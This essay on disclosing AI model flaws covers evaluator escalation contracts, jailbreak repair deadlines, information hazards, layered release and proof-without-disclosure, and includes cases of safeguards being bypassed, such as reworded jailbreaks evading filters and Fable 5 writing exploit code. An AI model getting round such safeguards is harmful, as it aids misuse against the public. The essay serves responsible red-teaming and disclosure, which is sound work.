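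Transluce probably couldn't warn the public before Tuesday, because the model would still be internal-only. Even after the launch, Transluce might have to repeat the test on the released version, because it expects to publish only assessments of released models. OpenAI would also see the report before publication and could ask for redactions.

If Apollo had heard about the logs from an engineer, it would need either OpenAI's attestation or its own evidence before it could publish. Apollo would do best to spend Thursday reproducing the behaviour, because it could then describe what it found without an attestation. OpenAI couldn't ask Apollo to remove the finding merely because it would spoil the launch, but it could ask for redactions and more time. A report before Tuesday seems unlikely.

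METR could try to publish a warning about an Anthropic model before launch, since Anthropic has no veto. But if Anthropic had the same redaction rights as in November, it could remove any non-public information, which might include the model's name and release date. METR might be left with a warning about an unnamed model and a note that Anthropic had removed important details. Officials and journalists would still know to ask Anthropic what it was about to release.

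METR could go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the senior employee responsible for the company's safety policy. Charnock and colleagues suggest taking unresolved concerns to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects most of the board. METR would be better off having a written right to do this than hoping the trustees would listen.

Even a copy of Section 10A would be a little slow. If the evaluator reported to the board on Friday, the developer would have until Monday to notify the regulator. If it didn't, the evaluator would have until Tuesday, the day of the launch. An AI contract should count hours instead of business days. It could say:

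- A named senior employee must reply in writing within 24 hours of receiving a severe finding and say whether the release will wait.
- If the evaluator receives no reply or considers it inadequate, it must send the full findings to the board's safety committee, which has another 24 hours to decide.
- If the developer still intends to release the model, the evaluator must inform a named government body in confidence.
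- Any delay to publication ends if the developer releases the model without fixing the problem. The evaluator may then publish its conclusion without hazardous detail.

If the evaluator sent its first notice at noon on Thursday, it could inform the government by noon on Saturday, about three days before the launch. An official might not have enough time to intervene, but informing the government would give the developer a reason to reconsider.

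The contract would also have to define "severe". Charnock and colleagues leave the criteria for escalation open. One option is to build on OpenAI's guidance, which Constantin explains defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. A finding could count as severe if it contradicts a claim that the developer is relying on to justify the release. In the example, this would be the claim that the developer's monitoring can catch misbehaviour. The evaluator would have to prove only that one of the stated reasons for thinking the model safe was wrong, not that a disaster was likely.

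A false alarm could still make the developer miss a launch date, and an evaluator with five days may well make mistakes. But this clause only lets the evaluator force the developer to answer, not to wait. The committee might look at the evidence and reasonably decide to go ahead.

Developers may resist the government step most. Charnock and colleagues warn that it could increase developers' legal and reputational risks and make them less willing to host evaluators voluntarily. They recommend starting with internal escalation and adding government bodies as embedded assessments mature. An evaluator that can't secure the government step should at least insist on direct access to the board and a time limit. It should also ask the developer to preserve any whistleblowing rights its staff have.

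### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Most public criticism of OpenAI's pilots concerns access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages.

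These limits also affect escalation, because an evaluator can't escalate a problem it never hears about. OpenAI has approved certain employees to speak to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer whose manager doesn't want to hear their concerns about a launch therefore can't raise them confidentially with Apollo.

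OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and can seek official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the access was deep and covered some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

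The reply reasonably defends a first pilot, but it doesn't answer the complaint that Altman promised more. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilots don't meet Altman's commitment, and he reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's assessments. Goodfire may help OpenAI fix its models, but someone looking for a check on the company should put more weight on the other three.

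More access wouldn't satisfy every critic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too closely connected to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks the independence rules for auditors would probably disqualify METR.

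Gyges is right that an evaluator with a voluntary contract isn't a regulator, but METR's work is more than a formality, since it has published an uncomfortable conclusion about Anthropic. The contract could reduce the problem of revocation by keeping escalation and publication rights in force after termination. A developer that ended an assessment after a bad finding would then still have to let the finding reach the board.

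Rotating evaluators would help limit personal ties, though few people have the necessary skills and newcomers need time to learn a developer's systems. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that evaluators wait for a set period before taking a job at a company they have assessed. Section 10A imposes a similar cooling-off period on some auditors.

### The White House Accord's outside auditors

Several developers have also promised the US government to hire outside evaluators. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 and says the Accord includes a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four pilots as part of honoring the Accord.

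The Accord is voluntary, and Anthropic's description of it mentions no duty for these outsiders to report a dangerous finding to the government. Unless its full terms go further, an auditor that discovered an ignored warning would need permission from its own contract or another law to tell an official. The White House could settle this by asking companies to accept a reporting duty like the one in Section 10A.

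State laws may increase the number of auditors. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. An annual audit could reveal that a developer had ignored warnings, but it would rarely take place in the five days before a launch.

For now, auditors will have to negotiate their own right to report findings outside the company. They have some leverage, because a company that has publicly pledged to work with outsiders needs some who will sign an agreement.

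## Whether deadlines get model flaws fixed

Researchers have spent more than twenty years studying how software vendors respond to disclosure, but the evidence on AI developers is a handful of cases. Testers who set deadlines expect developers to fix a flaw sooner if they know when it will become public. Google's view of jailbreaks suggests that when a repair takes long-term work by several teams, a 90-day deadline will mostly lead to announcements of unfixed flaws.

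### What publication does to vendors and attackers

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) studied records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. They found that publicly disclosing a flaw made vendors 137% more likely to patch it, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched faster when CERT/CC handled the flaw, perhaps because it had better contacts or supplied better analysis. How quickly a vendor responds may therefore depend partly on who sends the report.

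The study by Arora and colleagues is good evidence that publicity matters, but it isn't quite evidence about deadlines, because it measured the effect of publication and a deadline works mainly through the threat of publication. The people who found the flaws also chose which ones to publish, so the published flaws may have differed from the others in ways the analysis didn't account for.

Publication helps attackers too. For *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) monitored 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, for attempts to exploit 328 flaws. They took nine samples of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. In a comparison of newly published flaws with flaws that stayed secret, publishing without a patch added 0.74 attacks per machine per day. The increase was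 0.11 in a regression that allowed for lasting differences between flaws. Attackers tried only 44 of the 328 flaws, so neither figure is precise, and the two methods gave opposite results on whether patching a published flaw raises or lowers attacks.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure made attacks start earlier and reach more targets than more limited disclosure did, but didn't change the total number of attacks. For a weapons jailbreak, an earlier start could be dangerous by itself, because one success might be enough to cause serious harm.

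*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* uses an economic model to weigh faster patches against the harm from attacks. Arora and colleagues conclude that a limited period of secrecy is better than permanent secrecy or instant publication. The best length presumably depends on how fast the vendor can produce a good patch and how much damage attackers do in the meantime, but there are hardly any estimates of either for jailbreaks.

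### Project Zero's fix times

Schoen (2022) looked at 376 flaws that Google's Project Zero reported under its 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021. Vendors had fixed 351 of them and declined to fix 14. Fixes took 61 days on average, and about 5% missed both the deadline and the 14-day grace period. Linux developers averaged 25 days, Microsoft 83 and Oracle 109, though Oracle fixed only seven flaws.

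The average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021. The deadline was 90 days throughout, so a shorter deadline can't explain the improvement. Schoen suspects that vendors had become used to deadlines and had learned from one another, but warns that changes in what Project Zero's researchers chose to study could also have affected the average.

Project Zero has no control group of similar flaws reported without a deadline. Its reports may also get unusual attention, as Schoen acknowledges, because vendors trust the team and know that it will publish. Project Zero understands that some vendors have put its reports ahead of others that came without a deadline, so the deadline may have got some flaws fixed sooner by delaying fixes for others. But there is some evidence of wider improvement. One vendor's response time on the same product improved by 40% over seven years, and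 another began releasing security updates twice as often in response to the policy.

The details of a deadline policy may matter less than having one. Project Zero's 2020 rule of always waiting the full 90 days gave vendors a reason to ship fixes early, so users had time to install them. But The Verge Today's *Google project zero 30 day grace period security bugs* quotes Project Zero's Tim Willis saying that the team "didn't observe a significant shift in patch development timelines".

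Recent fix times look similar. Google Project Zero's public log, *Reporting Transparency*, lists 57 reports from 2026 that had completed the process by 3 November, after an average of about 48 days. The average leaves out reports that were still open, including six that had passed the deadline without a fix. The two oldest had been open for more than 230 days. Five of the six were about Google's own Pixel phones or Android, so even Google sometimes misses the deadlines its own team sets.

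Software vendors spend much of their repair time delivering the fix to users. Schoen found that the developers of WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, took about 12 days to write a public patch and another 61 to release it to users. But an AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can change a safeguard for everyone at once. If jailbreaks were as easy to repair as ordinary bugs, testers could reasonably set deadlines much shorter than 90 days.

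### How jailbreaks differ from software bugs

A jailbreak may work on several developers' models. Longpre and colleagues give the example of a universal jailbreak that affects Meta's Llama models and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Suppose Anthropic blocks it within two weeks and Google does nothing. If the tester publishes the prompt at the deadline, attackers can use it against Google's models. If the tester says nothing until everyone has a fix, the slowest developer controls the publication date. It would be better to give each developer its own deadline and then publish how each one responded, but not the prompt.

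A repair may also block one wording of an attack while the underlying method still works. For example, a prompt might get a model to answer 80 of 100 harmful questions. After the repair, the original prompt gets no answers, but reworded versions still get 50. The developer could announce in good faith a fix that an attacker might get around within hours.

A broader repair, such as a filter strict enough to catch every rewording, might also block harmless requests from a chemistry student or a hospital's security team. Software patches sometimes break things too, but a vendor can usually test whether the product still works as intended. An AI developer has to judge which requests are harmless, and if rushed, it may block too much and then loosen the filter when customers complain.

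Finally, outsiders can't easily confirm that a developer has repaired a model. Researchers can study a software patch, and so can attackers, which is one reason Project Zero publishes details soon after a fix. An AI developer that retrains a filter on its own servers releases nothing comparable. This gives attackers less to work from, but testers can't easily tell why an old prompt has stopped working. The developer may have fixed the flaw, replaced the model or restricted the tester's account. Barton-Cooper had this problem when xAI's models became more resistant.

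A tester can reduce uncertainty about whether a flaw has been fixed by agreeing on a test with the developer at the start. They would choose a set of harmful questions, a number of attempts, and a success rate below which both would consider the flaw fixed. The test should include reworded prompts that the developer hasn't seen, and harmless questions to check that the filter doesn't block too much.

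### Google's objection and the evidence for quick repairs

By October 2025, Google had paid outsiders more than $430,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google excludes jailbreaks because it says fixing them takes long-term work, reasoning that Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer can block a whole type of jailbreak after seeing a few examples. The tests covered six types of jailbreak and three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, each with a separate filter that checked incoming prompts. In the hardest version, the researchers gave the defence only one successful example of each type. A language model then generated up to 1,000 similar prompts per type, and the researchers retrained the filter on these together with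 harmless requests.

The retrained filter cut the success rate of the same types of jailbreak by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants it had not seen by a factor of more than 15. It refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, although Peng and colleagues think this was partly because they trained and tested it on requests from the same collection.

These results weaken Google's argument, but the test was easier than defending a model on sale today. The researchers chose the variants in advance, so nobody studied the new filter and designed an attack against it. They also assumed a developer could recognise harmful answers after the model had given them, which is harder when the answers concern an obscure step in making a weapon.

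A 15-fold reduction may not be enough to prevent the most serious harms, either. A jailbreak that worked 60% of the time would still work 4% of the time. An attacker who made 25 independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer noticed the failures and closed the account.

Google and its critics may be talking about different repairs. Making a model resist an entire method of attack could take years of research, while retraining a filter on a reported jailbreak is much less work. Peng and colleagues propose rapid response because attackers have broken some of the best defences within hours of release. Ninety days seems generous for the developer to check the report, retrain the filter and test it. A tester can therefore set a deadline for measurably reducing the jailbreak's success rate without expecting the developer to solve the general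 problem.

### AI disclosures with known dates

Two papers from 2023 are early examples of researchers warning AI developers before publication. In July, Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which presented an automated way to produce jailbreaks. They developed the attacks on open-weight models, but many also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and, less often, Anthropic's Claude. The researchers told the companies beforehand and expected them to block the exact examples in the paper, but were unsure whether anyone could fix the underlying weakness.

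Nasr, Carlini and colleagues gave OpenAI the conventional 90 days before publishing a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on 28 November. They thought blocking their particular attack would be fairly easy, but stopping a model from memorising its training data would be much harder.

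Developers responded less consistently in the later cases. xAI sent Barton-Cooper only an automated reply, while Anthropic fixed the monitoring bug within a day of METR reporting it.

| Case | Notice | Reply | Time to fix | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated jailbreaks, 2023 | Before publication in July | Not reported | Not reported | The method and some examples |
| ChatGPT training data, 2023 | 90 days, from 30 August | Not reported | Not reported | The attack and its results |
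| xAI universal jailbreak, 2025 | October 2025 | Automated only | Unknown; later models were more resistant | The company, month and type of answer, but no prompt |
| Anthropic monitoring bug, 2026 | During METR's March assessment | Anthropic fixed the bug | Within 24 hours | METR's report |

None of these cases shows that a deadline made a developer fix a model sooner. The only case with a known repair time involved no published deadline. METR also had advantages that Barton-Cooper lacked, including a well-defined bug and direct contact with the company. The xAI case shows that a developer can ignore a serious report for months, but not that a deadline would have changed this.

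The software evidence still makes it plausible that deadlines would help, especially when a developer can fix a flaw but hasn't assigned anyone to it. Testers could improve the evidence on model flaws by publishing four dates for every case: when they sent the report, when a person first replied, when the developer said it had made a change, and when the tester confirmed the change.

### Open-weight models

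A deadline can't get a flaw fixed in copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The developer can release a safer version, but anyone can keep the old one. Software vendors have a similar problem with users who don't install patches. However, most software users want to be safe from attack, while someone who wants help with a weapon would prefer the copy with weaker safeguards.

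Zou and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts for open-weight models can also work on closed models. A tester should consider that risk before publishing such a prompt, even though publication may add little risk for the open-weight model itself, because anyone who has its parameters can already retrain it to stop refusing.

The organisations that can still act are hosts, which run the model on their servers for other people, and deployers, which build products on it. Peng and colleagues defended two open-weight models, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, with a filter outside the model. A host could add such a filter without waiting for the developer. It wouldn't affect people who run their own copies, but it would protect the versions that are easiest to use.

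Testers should therefore tell major hosts as well as the developer. Longpre and colleagues want some reports to reach companies that build on other developers' models, such as Cursor and Perplexity. Early public notices like those Willis announced for software would also help, because hosts could then ask the developer for examples to train their filters.

Dozens of companies may run a popular model, so telling every host would make a leak likely. A tester could tell the few largest first and warn the rest publicly at the deadline, without revealing the prompt. Unlike the hosts, the developer should test its next model against the jailbreak before releasing it, because it cannot withhold the parameters afterward.

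If the finding is a dangerous capability, a deadline for the developer achieves even less. Hosts can restrict access, but the people most determined to misuse the model can run it themselves. An early warning does more good if it goes to those who could defend against the resulting attacks. For example, if an open-weight model is unusually good at breaking into a certain kind of software, the software's vendor needs to know before the public does.

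### Which findings suit a deadline

Deadlines work best when one developer controls the affected system, can make a specific change and can let the tester check the result. Examples include an AI agent that leaks customers' data and a bug in a developer's monitoring system. These flaws are similar enough to ordinary software bugs that Project Zero's record is a reasonable guide. Since users don't have to install the fix, CERT/CC's 45-day deadline would often be enough.

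A deadline also suits a universal jailbreak of a model that runs on the developer's own servers, if the tester asks for something achievable. Barton-Cooper could have given xAI 90 days to acknowledge his report, retrain a filter and show that the jailbreak and its close variants worked much less often. If xAI had missed the deadline, he could have said so publicly. If it had met the deadline but attackers could still find new variants, he would have had less reason to criticise the company, because no developer knows how to prevent every jailbreak.

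Deadlines for a complete repair make little sense for dangerous capabilities or for broad behaviour such as deception. Nobody can estimate how long it would take to remove the problem, and the developer may not know whether removal is possible. The tester should instead set a date by which the developer would have to restrict the model, add monitoring or explain why it considers the risk acceptable. The developer can't reasonably object that this is technically impossible, and its answer would give a regulator or an outside expert something definite to assess.

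## How much can be told, and to whom, without helping misuse

When the developer misses the tester's deadline, the tester has to decide what to publish. The working prompt is the obvious thing to leave out, but other parts of a report can also help an attacker. If the report leaves out too much, officials and other developers can't act on it.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of his types apply to model testing. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop without being given the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing out a particularly potent possibility, even one already public.

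A tester's evidence is mostly a data hazard. Someone with the jailbreak prompt can use it to question the model until the developer blocks the prompt, and someone with the model's answers doesn't need the model. A sentence explaining how the jailbreak works may be an idea hazard, because an experienced attacker might be able to rebuild the prompt from it.

Attention hazards are the easiest to overlook. Bostrom points out that people who want to do harm must search through many possible methods for one that works. A tester who announced that a model was surprisingly good at one stage of making a particular weapon would shorten that search, even without giving any instructions. Reporting that a model has a universal jailbreak reveals much less, so testers can usually name the model more safely than the weapon.

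Secrecy can also backfire, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An obscure jailbreak may likewise become famous if the developer threatens the tester over it, or if the tester boasts about how dangerous it is.

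### Six layers of a finding

A tester can limit these hazards by splitting a finding into layers and giving each recipient only the layers they need.

| Layer | Who needs it to act | What is lost by withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw exists | Everyone, including the public | Nobody outside can ask why it is still open |
| Which model | The developer, authorities and companies that use the model; the public by the deadline | Officials don't know whom to contact, and suspicion falls on every developer |
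| How severe | The developer and authorities; the public in general terms | The report waits behind trivial ones, and the developer can downgrade it unchallenged |
| Class of technique | The developer and other developers; safety researchers after a fix | Other developers can't check their own models |
| Working prompt | The developer, other developers whose models it works on, and anyone reproducing the result | The developer can't easily reproduce the flaw or test a repair |
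| The model's output | A domain expert, such as a chemist or biologist | Nobody can tell whether the answers would really help |

The output should usually go to the fewest people. Correct instructions for making a weapon remain dangerous even after the developer fixes the model, whereas a prompt loses much of its value to attackers once the developer blocks it. The tester needn't send the output to the developer, who can generate it by running the prompt. The domain expert can judge the output without seeing the prompt.

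Testers need to word public statements about severity carefully. The statement "A specialist rated some of the answers as serious" gives the public enough information to ask questions, but a list of the steps the model explained well would be an attention hazard.

### An invented biological finding

Suppose a researcher who is not a biologist finds a prompt that gets Model A to answer nine of ten restricted questions about a dangerous pathogen. The same prompt gets Model B, made by another company, to answer four of them. Both models run only on their developers' servers.

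On the first day, the researcher sends both developers the prompt, its success rate, the test times and a publication date 90 days away. The researcher keeps one encrypted copy of the answers and deletes any other copies.

The researcher then asks a biosecurity specialist to read Model A's nine answers in confidence. The specialist finds that six repeat textbook material, two are wrong and one would save a trained person a lot of time. This makes the finding narrower but more credible, and the researcher sends the specialist's assessment to both developers.

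Model B's developer replies and retrains its filter within a month. Model A's developer still hasn't answered after 15 days, so the researcher writes to a public authority, giving the model's name, the dates, the specialist's grade and the class of technique. An official responsible for biosecurity may also need the name of the pathogen, which the researcher can give over a secure channel.

On day 90, the researcher announces that Model A's developer has not replied to a report of a universal jailbreak that defeats the model's biological safeguards. The researcher gives the date of the report and the specialist's general conclusion, and says that a second developer fixed the same problem in a month. The researcher doesn't name the pathogen, describe the technique or identify the useful answer.

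The public now knows enough to press Model A's developer. But independent researchers can't check the claim or use the technique to build better defences, and the developer can say the claim is exaggerated.

### The Paraphrase project

The closest precedent for releasing a dangerous finding in layers comes from biology. In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. Companies that make DNA to order use software to catch requests for toxins and pathogens. Horvitz and Wittmann wanted to know whether freely available AI tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that it kept its structure, and perhaps its effect, but evaded the software. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this rewriting to paraphrasing a sentence.

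They generated thousands of variants of the toxin ricin and asked DNA companies, including Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to screen them. Almost all the variants passed. *Preventing the next bioweapon* (The Tech, 2025) describes how Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, tried 10,000 variants and caught almost none. His software looked for long stretches of DNA that matched known toxins, and the rewritten versions had none. But the AI tools had preserved the parts most important to the toxin's structure, so Beal could make the software look for those instead.

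| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Ricin variants passed the screening | Microsoft, some DNA and screening companies, workshop participants and a few officials |
| One to two weeks after discovery | Major screening platforms had a first patch | The same small circle |
| Until about July 2024 | The team tested and improved the patches on 72 proteins | A confidential group from companies, non-profits and government |
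| About July 2024 | The team disclosed the flaw and the patches | DNA companies worldwide, through an industry consortium |
| December 2024 | The team posted a preprint | The public, without many of the details |
| 2 October 2025 | *Science* published the paper | The public; approved researchers can request the rest |

The 72 proteins were 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins. The team predicted the structures of about 70,000 variants to estimate which were most likely to have kept their function, and the patched software caught almost all of the potentially hazardous ones. Nobody made the variants, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

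Deciding what to publish took far longer than the first repair. On a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann says the team wrote the paper within a month, then spent one and a half to two years working out how to release it. At the workshop, a biosecurity official from the US National Security Council had advised Horvitz not to distribute it. Some experts wanted full publication so that other researchers could build defences, while others wanted restraint. *Science* rejected the first submission because it was too vague to reproduce.

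*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) leaves the most sensitive material with IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit. IBBIS holds it in three tiers: the rewritten sequences, the sequences with a record of which ones the software caught, and the code. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that applicants give their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign agreements that include non-disclosure terms. Rejected applicants get the reasons and can contest them. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently, with provisions for releasing material once it is no longer dangerous.

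The team sorted the material by how much each item would add to what someone could already do with public tools. According to Microsoft, Beal saw no benefit in denying access to people who could already repeat the experiment themselves. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS says that the final paper restored a lot of information missing from the preprint, and that biologists found the paper more convincing than earlier warnings because it contained data.

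AI testers can make the same comparison. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's essay showed that testers can build universal jailbreaks from public methods. Reporting that one of those methods still works on a new model therefore adds little to what attackers can already find, but describing a new method could help them a great deal.

The Paraphrase project is good evidence that a group can warn an industry privately and publish useful results later. It doesn't show how to deal with an unresponsive developer, because the DNA companies wanted the fix and Horvitz could approach their chief executives. The long debate over publication did little harm because the companies had already patched their software. If a developer hasn't fixed a jailbreak, a similar debate would leave the public unaware of the flaw for two years.

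Most testers couldn't afford a managed-access system. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative said that independent academics and small groups lack the money for one. A coordinator would probably have to run it for them.

### When one person can decide for everyone

A tester who feels sure that publishing a prompt is safe should consider how many other people could publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines groups in which any member, acting alone, can take a step that affects everyone. Even if all the members want what is best, the group will take harmful steps too often, because the member who acts is the one most optimistic about the outcome.

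Suppose that 20 testers find the same jailbreak and that publishing the prompt would do more harm than good. If each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging publication safe, the chance that all 20 keep quiet is 0.95^20, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance that at least one publishes. For N testers who each have a probability p of making this mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five testers it is 23%, and with 100 it is over 99%.

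These figures are too high if the testers tend to make the same mistakes. If all 20 relied on the same expert, they would mostly be right or wrong together, and the chance of publication would be closer to 5%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. Testers can share their evidence and reasoning, but they may not know who else has found the jailbreak, and discussing it could leak it. A tester who can't consult the others can assume that their own estimate is the most optimistic and require a larger margin of safety. In one version of the model, where estimates have a typical error of 1, a member of a group of two should act only if they estimate the benefit to be above 0.54. In a group of four, the threshold rises to 1. Testers can also keep their own opinions but let a majority vote or an institution decide, and for a working prompt that institution could be a coordinator.

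The opposite failure is letting any one person block something useful. The review of the Paraphrase paper came close to this. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience told the National Academies workshop that the most cautious reviewers tended to have outsized influence, because the authors kept removing information until every reviewer was satisfied. If 20 reviewers each have a veto and an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe and useful paragraph, the paragraph has a 64% chance of being cut.

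All the testers may also stay silent about a flaw that the public should know about. If 20 testers each had an independent 50% chance of saying nothing, the chance of all 20 staying silent would be about one in a million. But if they all signed the same NDA, or each assumed that someone else had already reported the flaw, the same reason could keep them all silent, and the public might never hear of it.

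*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has a better record than the theory implies. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have opposed it. They reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have made some unilateral action useful in the past.

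The two sides are easier to reconcile if testers treat the layers of information differently. Announcing that a developer has ignored a report resembles Ellsberg's leak, because it exposes an institution's conduct, and a mistaken announcement can be corrected. Publishing a working weapons prompt is more like the *Progressive* magazine's decision to publish how a hydrogen bomb works, since nobody can take the information back. A tester who is free to publish can reasonably decide alone to reveal that the flaw exists, which model has it and a general severity grade. Before releasing a new technique, a prompt or the model's output, they should get agreement from people with no stake in publication.

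### Proving a finding without revealing it

A tester who withholds the prompt needs another way to answer a developer that denies the finding. The easiest is to publish a dated hash, as Anthropic already does for software flaws. When Anthropic published such hashes in April 2026, over 99% of the flaws its model had found were still unpatched, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*.

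A hash doesn't show that the report behind it is true. A dishonest tester could hash an invented transcript, or hash ten predictions and later reveal only the correct one. An attacker can also guess a short prompt and check whether each guess produces the same hash. The tester can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing. The tester should hash the summary, the prompt and the output separately, so that they can later reveal the summary alone. Thieves can also learn from a public hash who has the prompt, which is an example of what Bostrom calls a "knowing-too-much hazard".

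A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In March 2026, Google's quantum computing researchers announced a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography that protects many cryptocurrencies. They kept the designs, called circuits, secret. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that they published a zero-knowledge proof so that others could verify the claim. Craig Gidney, one of the researchers, writes that this gave defenders the information they needed for planning without giving attackers the circuits.

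The method had problems within weeks. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company used bugs in Google's software to forge a proof of a better result than Google's. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. By early June, others had reproduced and improved the secret circuits, according to PostQuantum's *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). Gidney says the team hadn't expected the proofs to last the year.

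Zero-knowledge proofs are less suitable for jailbreaks. A computer can check what a circuit calculates, but a specialist has to judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. Proving that a closed model produced the answer would probably also require the developer's cooperation, which the tester doesn't have.

In a confidential expert review, the expert reads the output and publishes only a conclusion about whether it is dangerous. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure developed for the research organisation RAND. Reviewers rate the probability and impact of misuse on a five-point scale, then use a grid to place the research in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. Researchers doing higher-risk work may have to withhold methods or data, and in extreme cases stop the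 project. An independent body oversees the process.

A common scale helps experts see where they disagree, but not who is right. Diggans noted that nobody could make the redesigned proteins in a laboratory to see whether they were "excellent weapons". The instructions reviewers get may affect how easily they agree. Nick Sofroniew of the AI company EvolutionaryScale told the National Academies workshop that his company's reviewers agreed fairly easily, perhaps because it had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks. A tester should therefore ask an expert what the model's answers would let a particular kind of person do today, rather than whether the answers could ever be dangerous.

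In a live demonstration, an official or independent expert chooses the questions and watches the model answer. The questions can be harmless ones that the model normally refuses, so that the demonstration doesn't create more dangerous material. Answers to these questions would show that the safeguard failed, but not that the model knows how to make a weapon. The tester could also fake the answers on their own computer. Faking is much harder if the witness uses a separate computer and account, but the witness will probably see the prompt, and the developer may block the prompt before the demonstration ends.

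These methods work better together. Besides posting a hash, Barton-Cooper could have asked a chemist to grade the answers and shown the jailbreak to the UK AI Security Institute. His public notice could then have cited the chemist's conclusion and, with the institute's permission, the demonstration. xAI would have found that report harder to dismiss.

### Material that is illegal to hold or send

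Some evidence is illegal to keep, whatever the tester's motives. The main example is child sexual abuse material, which the *FLARE-AI* form does not accept. Child safety experts warned the *FLARE-AI* team that people reporting flaws could distribute this material by accident, but only one of the 12 systems the team surveyed gives any guidance on the subject. A tester who gets such output should stop testing and contact the responsible authority, without copying the material, attaching it to a report, or trying to produce more to show that the flaw is real.

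Export controls are a less obvious problem, because they can cover technical information as well as goods. Many of the toxins in the Paraphrase project were controlled. If a model explains how to produce a controlled toxin, emailing the answer to a foreign expert or developer could count as an export, and so could storing it on a server abroad. A tester who wants to warn authorities in several countries should send them a summary, and get legal advice before sending the model's output across a border.

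## What happened when a finding reached the White House

Testers can decide what to tell a public authority, but they have little say over what it does next. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went offline worldwide about a day after US officials heard that researchers had bypassed its safeguards.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model that Anthropic considered better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work, while Fable 5 went on general sale with much stronger safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

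Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that week and got it to identify software flaws, which Anthropic had intended its safeguards to prevent. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. The exact date is unclear.

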